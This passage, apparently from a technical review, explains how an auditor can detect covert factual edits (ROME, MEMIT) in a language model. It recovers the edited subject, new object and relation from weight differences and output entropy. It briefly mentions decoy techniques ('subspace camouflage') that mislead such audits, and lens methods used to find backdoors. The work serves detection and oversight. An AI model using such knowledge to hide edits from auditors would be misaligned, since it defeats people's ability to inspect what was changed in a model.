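| CounterFact, Llama-3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| zsRE, Llama-3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Making the list 5,000 times longer lowered the score by at most three points. In the worst case, Llama-3 on CounterFact, only about four of the ten million unedited names ranked in the top 100. This is the paper's strongest result for an auditor, because the list can be very broad. Someone who suspects that an edit concerns a person can test nearly every name they can collect.

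However, the added candidates are all people, so they probably compete less with edited cities, companies and products than with edited people, including people with the same surname. A long list of software versions or similarly named villages might make recovery harder when the edited subject is one of them. Sun and colleagues also ran this test only with MEMIT, so robustness to long lists is an inference for ROME.

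The auditor also needs C, or P in the case of AlphaEdit. By default, Sun and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia. On Llama-3, recall for MEMIT edits levelled off at 100 samples, whether these came from Wikipedia, from WikiText (a smaller collection of Wikipedia articles) or from the Pile (a large mixed collection of text). For AlphaEdit, ten samples were enough. An auditor can therefore estimate C from a small sample, even if the editor used a different source of text. A matrix estimated from so little text might not have an inverse, which editing requires, but the auditor only has to multiply by it.

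It is less clear why so little data is enough. Perhaps most of the tilt that C⁻¹ introduces comes from a few directions in which ordinary keys are very large, and a small sample is enough to find them. Or the names may be so far apart that even a poorly corrected direction is closest to the right one. Ranking the candidates against the uncorrected rows of ΔW would help to tell these explanations apart. That ranking gives the wrong name in the worked example, but the example has only three key entries.

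A publisher may also edit a model several times before releasing it. Sun and colleagues applied between two and ten successive batches of 100 edits and searched the accumulated difference. Recall stayed between 0.94 and 1.00, which is stronger evidence after two batches than after ten. If the list still has 2,000 candidates, random guessing would find a tenth of the edited subjects after two batches, when the auditor returns 200 names, and half of them after ten, when the auditor returns 1,000.

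### Names with similar keys

An auditor can't tell from average recall which names are easy to confuse. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for such names while studying why repeated edits damage a model. They calculated the fraction of one subject's edit that would also reach another, for every pair of subjects in 128 facts from CounterFact. Yan and colleagues used the same ratio.

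In layer 0, the first layer, some pairs were almost identical. The fraction for Vladimir Mayakovsky, a poet, and Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident, was between 0.87 and 0.98 in three sizes of GPT-2 and 1.00 in GPT-J. GPT-J also gave 1.00 for:

- Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1
- Patrick Rambaud and Pierre Trabaud
- Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov and Nikolay Nekrasov
- Croatia and Independent State of Croatia
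- Afghanistan and Kingdom of Afghanistan

The two names in each of these pairs have the same ending, and so probably the same last token. In GPT-J, two names with the same last token have the same key in layer 0. Each layer runs its attention step and MLP in parallel, so the layer 0 MLP receives nothing from earlier tokens. This fits the drop in the fraction from 1.00 for these pairs to 0.13 for the next one, Windows 2000 and Honda S2000. For GPT-J, it is a simpler explanation than the one Hu and colleagues suggest, which is that the subjects in each pair are closely related in the model's knowledge.

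Editors don't normally change layer 0. In GPT-J, MEMIT starts at layer 3, after three layers of attention that can bring in the rest of the name. The recall figures suggest that this is usually enough to give subjects with the same last token different keys. Six of the 8,128 possible pairs in the sample were different subjects with identical keys in layer 0. At that rate, a list of 2,000 subjects would contain about 1,500 such pairs, and each edited subject would share its key with one or two others on average. If those keys were still identical at layer 3, the other subjects would take many of the top 100 places, and GPT-J could not have reached a recall of 0.95. Shared last tokens may still explain some of the misses.

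Related subjects can also have similar keys without sharing a last token. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia for places where the key resembled that of a CounterFact subject. For Michael Jordan, the closest unrelated match was a passage about career assists ending in "Kobe". For the BMW Z3, it was a rally passage ending in "The Toyota Celica". They scored these matches with `kᵀC⁻¹k*` without correcting for key length, so a high score may partly reflect a long key. KSTER's cosine removes the effect of length.

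Aliases cause the opposite problem, in which one subject has several different keys. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write ten alternative names for each subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for Slovenia. In layer 5 of Llama-2, the fraction of the edit that reached the alternative name was generally below 0.4, and sometimes no higher than for a random key. ROME edits worked for only about 60% of the alternative names. In a plot of the keys for Slovenia, some alternatives lay close to the original and others far away. An auditor should therefore list each subject under every name an editor might plausibly have typed.

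None of these measurements directly gives KSTER's score, because they use C⁻¹ while KSTER takes the plain cosine between keys. The two can differ. In the worked example, B receives 1.25 times the edit intended for A, but the cosine between their keys is 0.8. Hu and colleagues compared keys in the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with and without whitening, a rescaling by `C^(-1/2)` that makes ordinary keys vary equally in all directions. The angles between most subjects' keys were close to 90 degrees after whitening, but they found no such tendency without it.

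An auditor could easily compare whitened keys instead, because multiplying ΔW by the square root of C gives rows along the whitened key. Whitening might push unrelated names further apart, but it might also exaggerate small differences between two sentences that contain the same name. In the worked example, it makes the comparison slightly worse, raising B's score from 0.80 to 0.86 while A's stays at 1. Testing both scores on the same edits would show which one an auditor should use.

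*Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly a ROME difference responds to different subjects. The study trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts about 200 entities and then edited the models. It calculated the response to a key as the singular value of ΔW times the dot product of its right singular vector and the key. In a six-layer model, the response averaged 19.2 for facts about the edited subject and 3.8 for facts that shared only the relation. In a 24-layer model, the averages were 7.3 and 5.7. The gap was smaller for a second set of invented facts, in which a few entities had most of the connections, and it also narrowed with depth. The averages for that set were 6.4 and 3.1 in the six-layer model, and 5.9 and 4.7 in the 24-layer model.

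If large models behaved like this, the response of the raw difference would identify subjects poorly. But every entity in these models was a single token at the start of the prompt, where keys are least typical. The measure also leaves out the multiplication by C and depends on the length of the key, so this result is more a reason to correct for both, as KSTER does, than to doubt KSTER's results.

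### When the right name is not on the list

In all of Sun and colleagues' experiments, the list contained every edited subject, but an auditor can't be sure that theirs will. The search ranks whatever names it receives, so some name always comes first, even if the editor changed a fact about a subject that isn't on the list. Sun and colleagues list the dependence on prepared candidates as a limitation and suggest that later methods might use gradients to search without a list.

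To decide whether to believe the top name, the auditor has to look at its score as well as its rank. Even the right name is unlikely to score exactly 1, because the auditor's sentence differs from the openings that the editor used. The auditor therefore needs to know how high the best wrong name tends to score. If keys pointed in random directions in GPT-2 XL's 6,400-dimensional space, the best of ten million wrong names would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with the recovered direction. Real keys are not random, and a related name or one with the same ending could score far higher. Recall can't be used to set a threshold, because it measures only whether the right names came out on top, not how far ahead they were.

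An auditor can estimate a threshold with the base model, and for ROME there is no need to make any edits. An ideal ROME difference multiplied by C gives the direction of k*, so the auditor can compute k* for known names and use those keys in place of recovered directions:

1. Choose a few thousand known subjects of different kinds, and compute each one's averaged key with random openings, as ROME does.
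2. Take the cosine between that key and the same subject's key in the fixed sentence. This shows how the right name scores.
3. Remove the subject and its aliases from the candidate list, and record the highest score among the remaining names. This shows how the best wrong name scores when the right one is missing.
4. Set the threshold between the two sets of scores, according to how many false identifications are acceptable.

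If the two sets overlap a lot, no threshold will work well, and the auditor should treat the top name as a lead to follow up. The threshold also depends on the length of the list, because a longer list gives wrong names more chances to score well. A batch edit has the same effect because the recovered space is larger. People, places and products may each need their own threshold.

The gap between the first and second names is a less reliable guide, because a small gap may only mean that the list contains two names for the same subject. A large gap does support the first name.

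Even if the two checkpoints answer differently about the top name, it may only be a close neighbour of the edited subject. Hu and colleagues point out that a layer 0 edit that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. If the list included Bukovsky but not Mayakovsky, Bukovsky would rank first and the model's answers about him would change too. To check for this, the auditor can add names close to the top one, such as aliases, people with the same surname, or other versions of the same product, and run the search again. If one of the new names scores clearly higher, the first answer was probably a neighbour of the edited subject.

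## Interpretability: reading the new object from the value direction

By matching the row factor, the auditor can learn that somebody changed a fact about the Eiffel Tower, but not that the new answer is Rome. The column factor, which points along the residual vector r*, contains that information. To turn r* into words, the auditor can treat it as the model's last hidden state and multiply the unembedding matrix by it. The matrix contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so this gives each token a score equal to the dot product of its vector with r*. The auditor hopes "Rome" will score highest.

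The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique in 2020 as the logit lens (logits are the scores the model turns into probabilities). Others call it vocabulary projection. It needs no training or prompt, so anyone with the two checkpoints can try it in seconds. But all the evidence that it would find the new object of a ROME edit is indirect.

### The projection in small numbers

In the worked example, r* = (3, −1). Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with the vectors (1, 0) for Rome, (0, 1) for Paris and (0.5, 0.5) for Oslo. Their scores are 3, −1 and 1, so Rome ranks first.

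The auditor could also project the value vector v*, which is r* plus the base output Wk*. Suppose Wk* is (−1, 2), which favours Paris. Then v* is (2, 1).

| Vector | Rome | Oslo | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| r* = (3, −1) | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| r* with the wrong sign, (−3, 1) | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| base output Wk* = (−1, 2) | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| v* = (2, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The scores of v* are the sums of the scores of r* and Wk*. Projecting r* therefore shows what the edit changed, while projecting v* also shows whatever the layer already produced for the Eiffel Tower. Rome leads by 2 in the first row and by 0.5 in the last. The residual r* looks like the better vector to read, and the auditor can also read it before finding the subject.

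In practice the two may give similar lists. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), which uses ROME to repair reasoning errors, caps the length of the change at four times the length of the original output, a typical setting for the search. If r* comes near that cap, it makes up most of v*.

A wrong sign does more harm because it puts Paris first, and an auditor who trusted that list would report Paris as the new object instead of the old one. Without a matched subject to determine the sign, the auditor has to read both ends of the list.

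### Why the new object might come first

Because layers only add to the hidden state, the edited MLP's contribution remains in the input to the unembedding matrix unless a later layer cancels it. ROME also chooses the value vector to make the new object likely. Its objective penalizes disturbing other predictions about the subject. *SUIT* (2025), a later editing paper, also includes a penalty on the vector's length when it states ROME's objective.

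The closest evidence comes from projecting gradients onto the vocabulary. A gradient is the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the opposite way. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gradient of an MLP matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per prompt token, and projects the factors of these matrices onto the vocabulary. For the matrix that ROME edits, the factor projected for each token is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output at that token. ROME's search starts from the base output, so its first step depends on this gradient at "Tower".

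At the end of the model, this vector should score the target highest. Suppose the base model gives Paris a probability of 0.8 and Rome and Oslo 0.1 each. Ignoring normalisation, the step that makes Rome more likely adds Rome's vector times 0.9 (one minus its probability) and subtracts the other vectors times their own probabilities. The result is (0.85, −0.85), which scores Rome at 0.85, Oslo at 0 and Paris at −0.85. In earlier layers, the gradient has passed back through the rest of the model, so this pattern could be lost.

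Katz and colleagues computed one gradient for each of 100 CounterFact prompts on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. When they edited the smallest GPT-2 to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the projected vectors in most layers gave "Paris", and some gave related words such as "Macron". In GPT-2 XL, the vectors at the prompt's last token consistently put the target at the extreme end of the ranking, and those at other tokens generally did too. The ranking was worse in the first few layers.

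This is encouraging for an auditor, but ROME computes r* over up to 20 steps, not from a single gradient. Its code uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales every entry of each step. The length penalty and the penalty on other predictions also affect the vector, so its final direction may be far from the one it started in.

### Why it might not

The main problem is that the edit and the answer are at different tokens. ROME changes the output at "Tower", where the unembedding matrix would predict the word after "Tower", but the model has to output "Rome" after "in". Attention has to carry the information there by copying attributes of the subject to the end of the prompt. *MicroLens* (2026), a tool for inspecting hidden states, shows this transfer between the two positions. In GPT-2 XL, another 30 layers follow the edited one. ROME optimizes the vector so that the model produces "Rome" after all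 of these layers, and nothing in its objective rewards a high score for "Rome" at "Tower".

In the small example, suppose the later layers swap the two entries of the vector. The search then has to put in (−1, 3) for (3, −1) to come out at the end. Projecting (−1, 3) gives Paris 3, Oslo 1 and Rome −1, so the original object, Paris, scores highest under the lens even though the edit works.

Real layers don't do anything so neat, but the lens does get worse with distance from the output. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the lens's failure in early layers as well established, and found that the top tokens there mostly fall outside the thousand most frequent ones, probably because most of the vocabulary is rare. A list of obscure, unrelated tokens is therefore a sign that the projection has failed. ROME usually edits layers early enough for this to matter. *Does Localization Inform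 Editing?* (2023) gives layer 6 as the default for GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

Even a readable list may mislead. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns that later layers can overwrite the top token, and that information the model relies on may not rank high. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. It extracted vectors that make three Llama models follow particular instructions, and found that projecting them offered "only limited interpretability". A vector can evidently control what a model writes without resembling the tokens involved. This is a weaker objection to reading "Rome", though, because a city is easier to put into one word than an instruction about format.

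Normalisation is a smaller problem. Before applying the unembedding matrix, the model rescales its hidden state and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Katz and colleagues include this step when they project a vector, but some researchers leave it out, and the learned weights can change the order of the tokens. Even with this step, the projection doesn't fully reproduce the model's computation, because the model normalises the whole hidden state and r* is only part of it.

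The optimiser also has a lot of freedom. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) added a penalty to the search that favours vectors with few large entries. The penalty greatly reduced the dot products between the residuals of different facts and only slightly raised the loss on the new answers. Shorter vectors may account for some of the reduction, but the result still suggests that quite different residuals can install the same object, and that they need not all lie close to that object's token.

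Finally, the unembedding matrix scores one token at a time. If the new object were the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an auditor could expect to see at most "Democratic", which would suggest an edit about a political party. A leading space or a capital letter also makes a different token, so the same word can appear several times in the list.

### Correcting for the later layers

Researchers have tried to fix the logit lens by translating a layer's vectors into the coordinates of the last layer before projecting them. The tuned lens learns a translation for each layer by matching the model's final predictions, so it predicts the output well. But according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate concepts.

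The Jacobian lens, from 2026, suits a ROME edit better. It measures how a small change to the hidden state at one token would change the final hidden states at that token and all later ones, averaged over many prompts. This gives one square matrix J per layer, and the auditor projects J times r* instead of r*. Because the average includes later tokens, the lens accounts for the route through attention, which the logit lens ignores. In the example with swapped entries, J would be the matrix that performs the swap, and projecting J times (−1, 3) would rank Rome first again.

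There are several reasons not to expect too much of it:

- The average may not describe any particular prompt. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average of many Jacobians has no reason to behave like any one of them.
- It describes small changes, and r* can be several times as long as the output it modifies.
- It works best in later layers than ROME usually edits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the most informative range at about 38% to 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Layer 18 of GPT-2 XL would be at the very start of such a range, and layer 6 of GPT-J well before it.
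- It may not work on the models that most ROME studies use. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that an attempt to reproduce it on GPT-2 failed.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* addresses the averaging problem by sorting each layer's activations into eight clusters and computing a separate J for each cluster. It uses these lenses to look for backdoors in fine-tuned models. For a ROME edit, the auditor could go further and compute J only from texts that mention candidate subjects, since r* acts at the end of a name.

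### What MLP vectors look like in the vocabulary

The idea of projecting an MLP's output comes from work on unedited models. Geva and colleagues, who proposed the lookup-table view of the MLP, argued in 2022 that each column of W raises the probability of a small set of related tokens. A ROME edit adds a multiple of r* to every column, so r* is the same kind of vector as those they projected.

However, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) explain in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* that most of these vectors mix several concepts. Those that represent fewer concepts tend to have higher kurtosis, a measure of how far a few extreme scores lie from the rest. They checked this on vectors that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept. The median one had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen vectors from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and than 95% in OLMo-7B.

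An auditor could also compute kurtosis from the column factor before knowing anything else about the edit, because kurtosis does not depend on a vector's sign or length. A high value would mean that r* singles out a few tokens, which makes the list worth reading, but it would not show that those tokens include the new object.

For mixed vectors, Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE, which searches near the original vector for directions with high kurtosis. After each round, it blocks the tokens it found so that the next round finds something else. To test the results, they had a language model describe each direction and write examples that fitted the description. They then checked whether these examples activated the neuron more than unrelated ones did. ROTATE's directions passed in 46% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% by chance. A simpler method,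 which repeatedly takes the projection's top tokens and blocks them, did no better than chance on Gemma-2.

That last result is a reason not to read too much into a list of top tokens, but it concerns a different task. The test was about what makes a neuron activate, while the auditor wants to know what r* makes the model output. ROME also builds r* for a single answer, so it may well be less mixed than a typical neuron.

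### What edited models show

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) study edits that seem to work but fail when the prompt contains a reminder of the old answer. For example, an edited model may name Tim Cook's new employer, but go back to answering Apple if the prompt begins by repeating "Apple" several times. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct models edited with ROME, they took the hidden state at the subject's last token in every layer and applied the unembedding matrix to it, without normalisation.

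The new object ranked above the original throughout the early layers, even with the reminder in the prompt, and its probability rose gradually with depth. So the edit leaves a trace of the new object at the subject, and the logit lens can detect it if the auditor already knows which two answers to compare.

Finding an unknown object is much harder. The rank axis in their plot is logarithmic and marked only at 1,000 and 10,000, so neither object seems to have ranked near the top of the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. These runs included reminders, which suppress the new object, and each hidden state also contains everything else the model has computed about the subject. Projecting r* alone removes that other information and might work considerably better. Still, if r* pointed strongly at the new object's token, that token would probably have ranked higher.

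The lens worked much better in the later attention layers. Xie and colleagues broke the output matrices of individual attention heads into singular vectors and kept the 10% that contributed most to the original answer. For one head in layer 27, this combination put the original answer among the top five tokens in 72% of cases, and the new answer in 4%. The choice of vectors favoured the original answer, and the prompts contained it, so the result is weak evidence of where the model stores the old fact. But it shows that a projection can be easy to read close to the output, where ROME doesn't normally make its edits.

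### Does the original object score below zero?

In the worked example, Paris scores −1. If this were typical, the auditor could read both objects from one vector, because the new object would score highest and the original lowest.

The calculation by Katz and colleagues gives some reason to expect it. Each step subtracts the vectors of competing tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and the strongest competitor at the start is usually the original object. The search therefore pushes against Paris even though ROME isn't given Paris as an input. The push fades as the search succeeds, because the amount subtracted shrinks with Paris's probability.

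The old object is harder to identify when it is similar to the new one. CounterFact usually replaces a city with a city and a language with a language, and related tokens tend to have similar vectors, so raising one token's score also raises the other's. If Paris had the vector (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0, 1), the same r* would give it a score of 1.8, which would rank second, just behind Rome and ahead of Oslo. Nothing in the ranking would show that Paris was the answer the edit removed.

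The ranks that Xie and colleagues report don't settle the question, since a token can rank below another and still have a positive score. Their hidden states also include the base output, which probably favours the original object. An auditor should therefore not treat the lowest-scoring token as the original object. Once the auditor knows the subject and relation, asking the base model for the object is safer.

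### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have projected r* from a set of ROME edits and counted how often the new object ranked first. KSTER, by Sun and colleagues, uses the weight difference only to find the subject, then obtains the objects by querying the models.

The experiment would require few resources. A researcher could make a few thousand CounterFact edits, project each r*, and record the rank of the new object's first token, both in the whole vocabulary and among the dataset's 749 objects. Ranking among the 749 objects is a fairer test for an auditor who has some idea of the relation. As a control, the researcher should also score each new object against the residual of a different edit with the same relation. If that works nearly as well, the projection is identifying the type of object, such as a city, but not the specific object, such as Rome. Repeating the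 test at several layers would show how much of the difficulty comes from depth.

### Letting the model decode the vector

The auditor can run the vector through the later layers instead of skipping them. Patchscopes does this by inserting the vector into the hidden state while the model processes an unrelated prompt, then letting the remaining layers run and reading the model's prediction. The vector passes through the attention, MLPs and normalisation as it normally would. In the example with swapped entries, these layers would turn (−1, 3) back into (3, −1). The model can also continue generating text, which might reveal the rest of a long name.

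Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this on fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each model and its base version, and averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states halfway through the layers, at each of the first five tokens. They then inserted this difference at the end of a prompt that repeats words on either side of an arrow, which encourages the model to name what the difference represents. Another language model chose how much to scale the difference.

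They did this for 33 fine-tuned models with one to 32 billion parameters. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the model. The logit lens gave weaker results on the same differences. For a model whose training had given it a preference for cats, "cat" came fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. The arrow from the prompt came first, with a probability of 0.95, so the list still needs some interpretation.

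The method was better at finding a topic than a precise fact, and an auditor of a ROME edit needs the precise fact. The researchers gave an AI agent these results, along with text that the models wrote with the difference added to their hidden states, and let it ask each model up to five questions. The agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models, but reached one of the top two grades, which required specific details, for only 30%.

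A ROME edit is easier in one respect, because the auditor can take the edit's direction, r*, from the weight difference without running any text. The edit moves every output of the matrix along r*, so subtracting the two models' hidden states directly after the edited layer would give the same direction at every token. But the fine-tuned models had seen their topic in thousands of documents, and the traces faded when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training. It isn't clear that a single edited fact would be as easy to read.

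The choice of prompt probably matters too. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes, ROME's search for v* also inserts a vector, but it uses a prompt about location and penalises changes to what follows "Eiffel Tower is a". A prompt that doesn't mention location may therefore reveal very little about the new object.

A better prompt would resemble the one the editor used. The auditor could take an unrelated name, such as the Louvre, add r* to the edited layer's output at the name's last token, and follow the name with different phrases. If the model now completes "The Louvre is located in" with "Rome", and other stand-in names give the same answer, this suggests both the new object and the relation. If "Rome" appears whatever phrase follows the name, this suggests only the object. Without a matched subject, the auditor would have to try both signs and a range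 of lengths for r*.

An auditor can also train a decoder. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on fine-tuned models with known changes. When the adapter is added to another fine-tuned model, that model describes in plain language how its training changed it. EditScope trains part of a model to output the new object of an edit. Both methods require many labelled examples, which an auditor who knows the editing method can produce.

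If the subject search has succeeded, the auditor may not need to decode r*, since they can prompt the edited model about the Eiffel Tower. Decoding r* is most useful when the right name isn't on the list. It could also help against subspace camouflage, which can make the subject search return a decoy but leaves the columns of the weight difference pointing along r*. If an auditor decodes "Rome" from those columns but the edited model doesn't output "Rome" when prompted about the top-ranked name, that name may be a decoy.

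## Comparing the two models' outputs to find the relation and both objects

After the subject search returns a name, the auditor still needs to find the relation, because the row factor contains little information about it. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) edited two facts at a time in GPT-J with MEMIT and found that the cosine similarity between the two keys was close to 1 whenever the facts shared a subject.

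The relation does affect the column factor. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) compared the gradients for different relations of the same subject and found them nearly perpendicular. But predicting the relation from the weights would take a classifier trained on many example edits. If an auditor can run both checkpoints, it is simpler to give them the same prompts about the Eiffel Tower and find the prompt for which their outputs differ most. This comparison is the second stage of KSTER.

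### Ranking prompts by the fall in entropy

Sun and colleagues put the recovered subject into each of 1,000 candidate prompts and run both models on the results. For each prompt and model, they compute the Shannon entropy of the next-token probabilities p(t):

`H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)`

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and it rises as the probability spreads out. ROME's search for v* makes the new object very likely after the edited prompt, so the entropy there should fall sharply. The search does not optimize for the same effect on other prompts.

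*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) had already found a similar pattern. Before editing, a model's highest next-token probabilities were about the same for the facts to be edited as for other facts. After editing, they were higher for the edited facts. MEND, an editor that uses a separately trained network to predict the weight change, also raised the probabilities for unedited facts, so a fall in entropy may be a less distinctive sign of an edited fact for editors outside ROME's family.

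KSTER scores each prompt by its relative fall:

`score = (H_base − H_edited) / (H_edited + ε)`

The constant ε is 10⁻⁹ and only prevents division by zero. Without it, the score equals `H_base / H_edited − 1`, so the method ranks prompts by the ratio of the two entropies.

As a small case, suppose each prompt about the Eiffel Tower has only three possible next tokens, and the two less likely ones share the remaining probability equally. For "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.8 and the edited model gives its own top token 0.98. For "The company that built the Eiffel Tower is based in", the figures are 0.6 and 0.9. For "The Eiffel Tower is made of", both are 0.99. With natural logarithms, this gives:

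| Prompt | Base entropy | Edited entropy | Fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is located in | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 4.7 |
| builder is based in | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| is made of | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The edited prompt ranks first only when the prompts are sorted by relative fall in entropy. Sorting by lowest entropy in the edited model would put "is made of" first, although the edit didn't affect it, and sorting by absolute fall would put the prompt about the builder first.

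The ratio also has a weakness, because it can be high even when each model gives nearly all its probability to one answer. For example, if the entropy for some prompt went from 0.01 to 0.001, the score would be 9.

### How often the true prompt comes out on top

Sun and colleagues built their list from the prompts in the first 2,000 records of CounterFact and zsRE, removed duplicates, and added others to reach 1,000. The list contains the true prompt, so one random guess would find it 0.1% of the time, and 20 would find it 2% of the time. The table shows how often the true prompt came first or near the top, for single ROME edits and for batches of 100 MEMIT edits.

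| Dataset and model | ROME, first | ROME, top 20 | MEMIT, first | MEMIT, top 5 | MEMIT, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| CounterFact, Llama-3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| zsRE, Llama-3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
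| zsRE, Qwen2.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Each ROME figure comes from only five edits. Across all 30 edits, the true prompt ranked first for 12 and in the top 20 for 27, so the true rate of ranking first could easily be anywhere from 25% to nearly 60%. The MEMIT figures come from far more edits and are probably a reasonable guide to ROME, because the method ranks prompts for one subject at a time and batch size made little difference. On CounterFact with GPT-J, the true prompt ranked first in 57% of cases with 10 edits and 50% with 100.

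The relation is harder to recover than the subject. For a typical CounterFact edit, the auditor gets a short list of prompts that almost certainly includes the right one, with about an even chance that it ranks first. Results are much worse on zsRE, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the more complex syntax of its questions.

The scoring may understate how often the method finds the relation, since only the exact prompt counts. If the editor used "Anaal Nathrakh, that was created in" and the method returned "Anaal Nathrakh was created in", that would count as a miss even though it would satisfy an auditor. Sun and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning the top five prompts were to the true one. For the MEMIT batches of 100, the average similarity was between 0.78 and 0.88, where 1 means identical. This is hard to interpret without knowing what five random prompts would score.

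When Sun and colleagues added 9,000 prompts written by Gemini 3.1 Pro to the list, top-20 recall for MEMIT fell by only one or two points on CounterFact. The loss on zsRE was three points for GPT-J, four for Llama-3 and eleven for Qwen2.5, although they describe the overall loss as no more than 2%.

The auditor can also skip the base model and choose the prompts with the lowest entropy in the edited model. In the MEMIT batches, this ranked the true prompt first in 31% to 37% of CounterFact cases, compared with 47% to 51% for the full score, and in 2% to 24% of zsRE cases, compared with 8% to 33%. The simpler method was never more than four points behind in placing the true prompt among the top 20. The base model therefore helps mostly with choosing among the leading prompts, and an auditor who plans to check 20 prompts by hand loses very little without it, as long as the subject is already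 known.

All these lists included the true prompt, but an older method needs no list. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) compared a model before and after an update and searched for the word sequences whose probability had risen most. They used beam search, which extends many partial sentences at once and keeps the most promising. They trained one model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, and the update added 25,000 tokens from a newsgroup on Middle East politics. Starting from the word "Turkey", the search returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result, a phrase that occurred six times in the added messages. The same search on the updated model alone didn't return the phrase in the first 10,000 results.

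An auditor could start such a search from "The Eiffel Tower" and see whether it finds "is located in Rome". This would be harder than the newsgroup case, where training had raised the probability of every word in the phrase. A ROME edit may raise the probability of only the last word, so the search would have to keep "is located in" as a candidate until it reached "Rome".

### Neighbouring relations and confused edits

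The ranking can fail in two ways. In the Llama-3 results on CounterFact, Sun and colleagues found one group of true prompts ranked between 6th and 100th and another between 700th and 1,000th, close to the bottom of the list.

Sun and colleagues' example of the first group is the band Anaal Nathrakh. The edit changed the model's answer to the prompt "Anaal Nathrakh, that was created in", which ranked 17th. Most of the top five were other prompts about places, such as "The headquarters of Anaal Nathrakh is in" and "Anaal Nathrakh was developed in". Sun and colleagues think the model failed to identify the subject as a band and treated it as something with a location, such as a company or software.

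The search for the value vector may be enough to explain this spillover, because nothing in it penalises answering every other question about a place with the same city. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) found similar spillover in GPT-J after both ROME and MEMIT edits. The edited models became more likely to answer other questions involving the subject or the relation with the new object, even when it made no sense. On many of these questions, they gave the new object a higher probability than the correct answer. The spillover could be just as strong for subjects the model knows well, so it may not be limited to obscure bands.

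The second group consists of edits that raise the entropy. Suppose the base model gives Paris a probability of 0.98 and Rome and Oslo 0.01 each, and the edited model gives Rome 0.6, Paris 0.3 and Oslo 0.1. The edit has worked, since Rome is now the most likely answer, but the entropy has gone up from 0.11 to 0.90 and the score is −0.88. Unaffected prompts score about zero, so they all rank above the true prompt, which is why these failures end up near the bottom of the list instead of in the middle.

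Sun and colleagues attribute them to a conflict between the edit and the covariance matrix. Because MEMIT only approximates its targets, such a conflict can leave the edited matrix well short of them. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) reports a large shortfall in one experiment. The target vectors gave the new answer an average perplexity of 1.02, which is almost complete certainty, but after MEMIT wrote them into the weights, the average rose to about 2,035 and the model gave the new answer in only 69% of cases. A second round of editing raised this to 98%.

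This problem is less likely with a single ROME edit, because the edit makes the matrix return v* exactly for the edited key. It could still happen if the search for v* stopped before the model assigned the new object a high probability, or if the auditor's prompt produced a somewhat different key.

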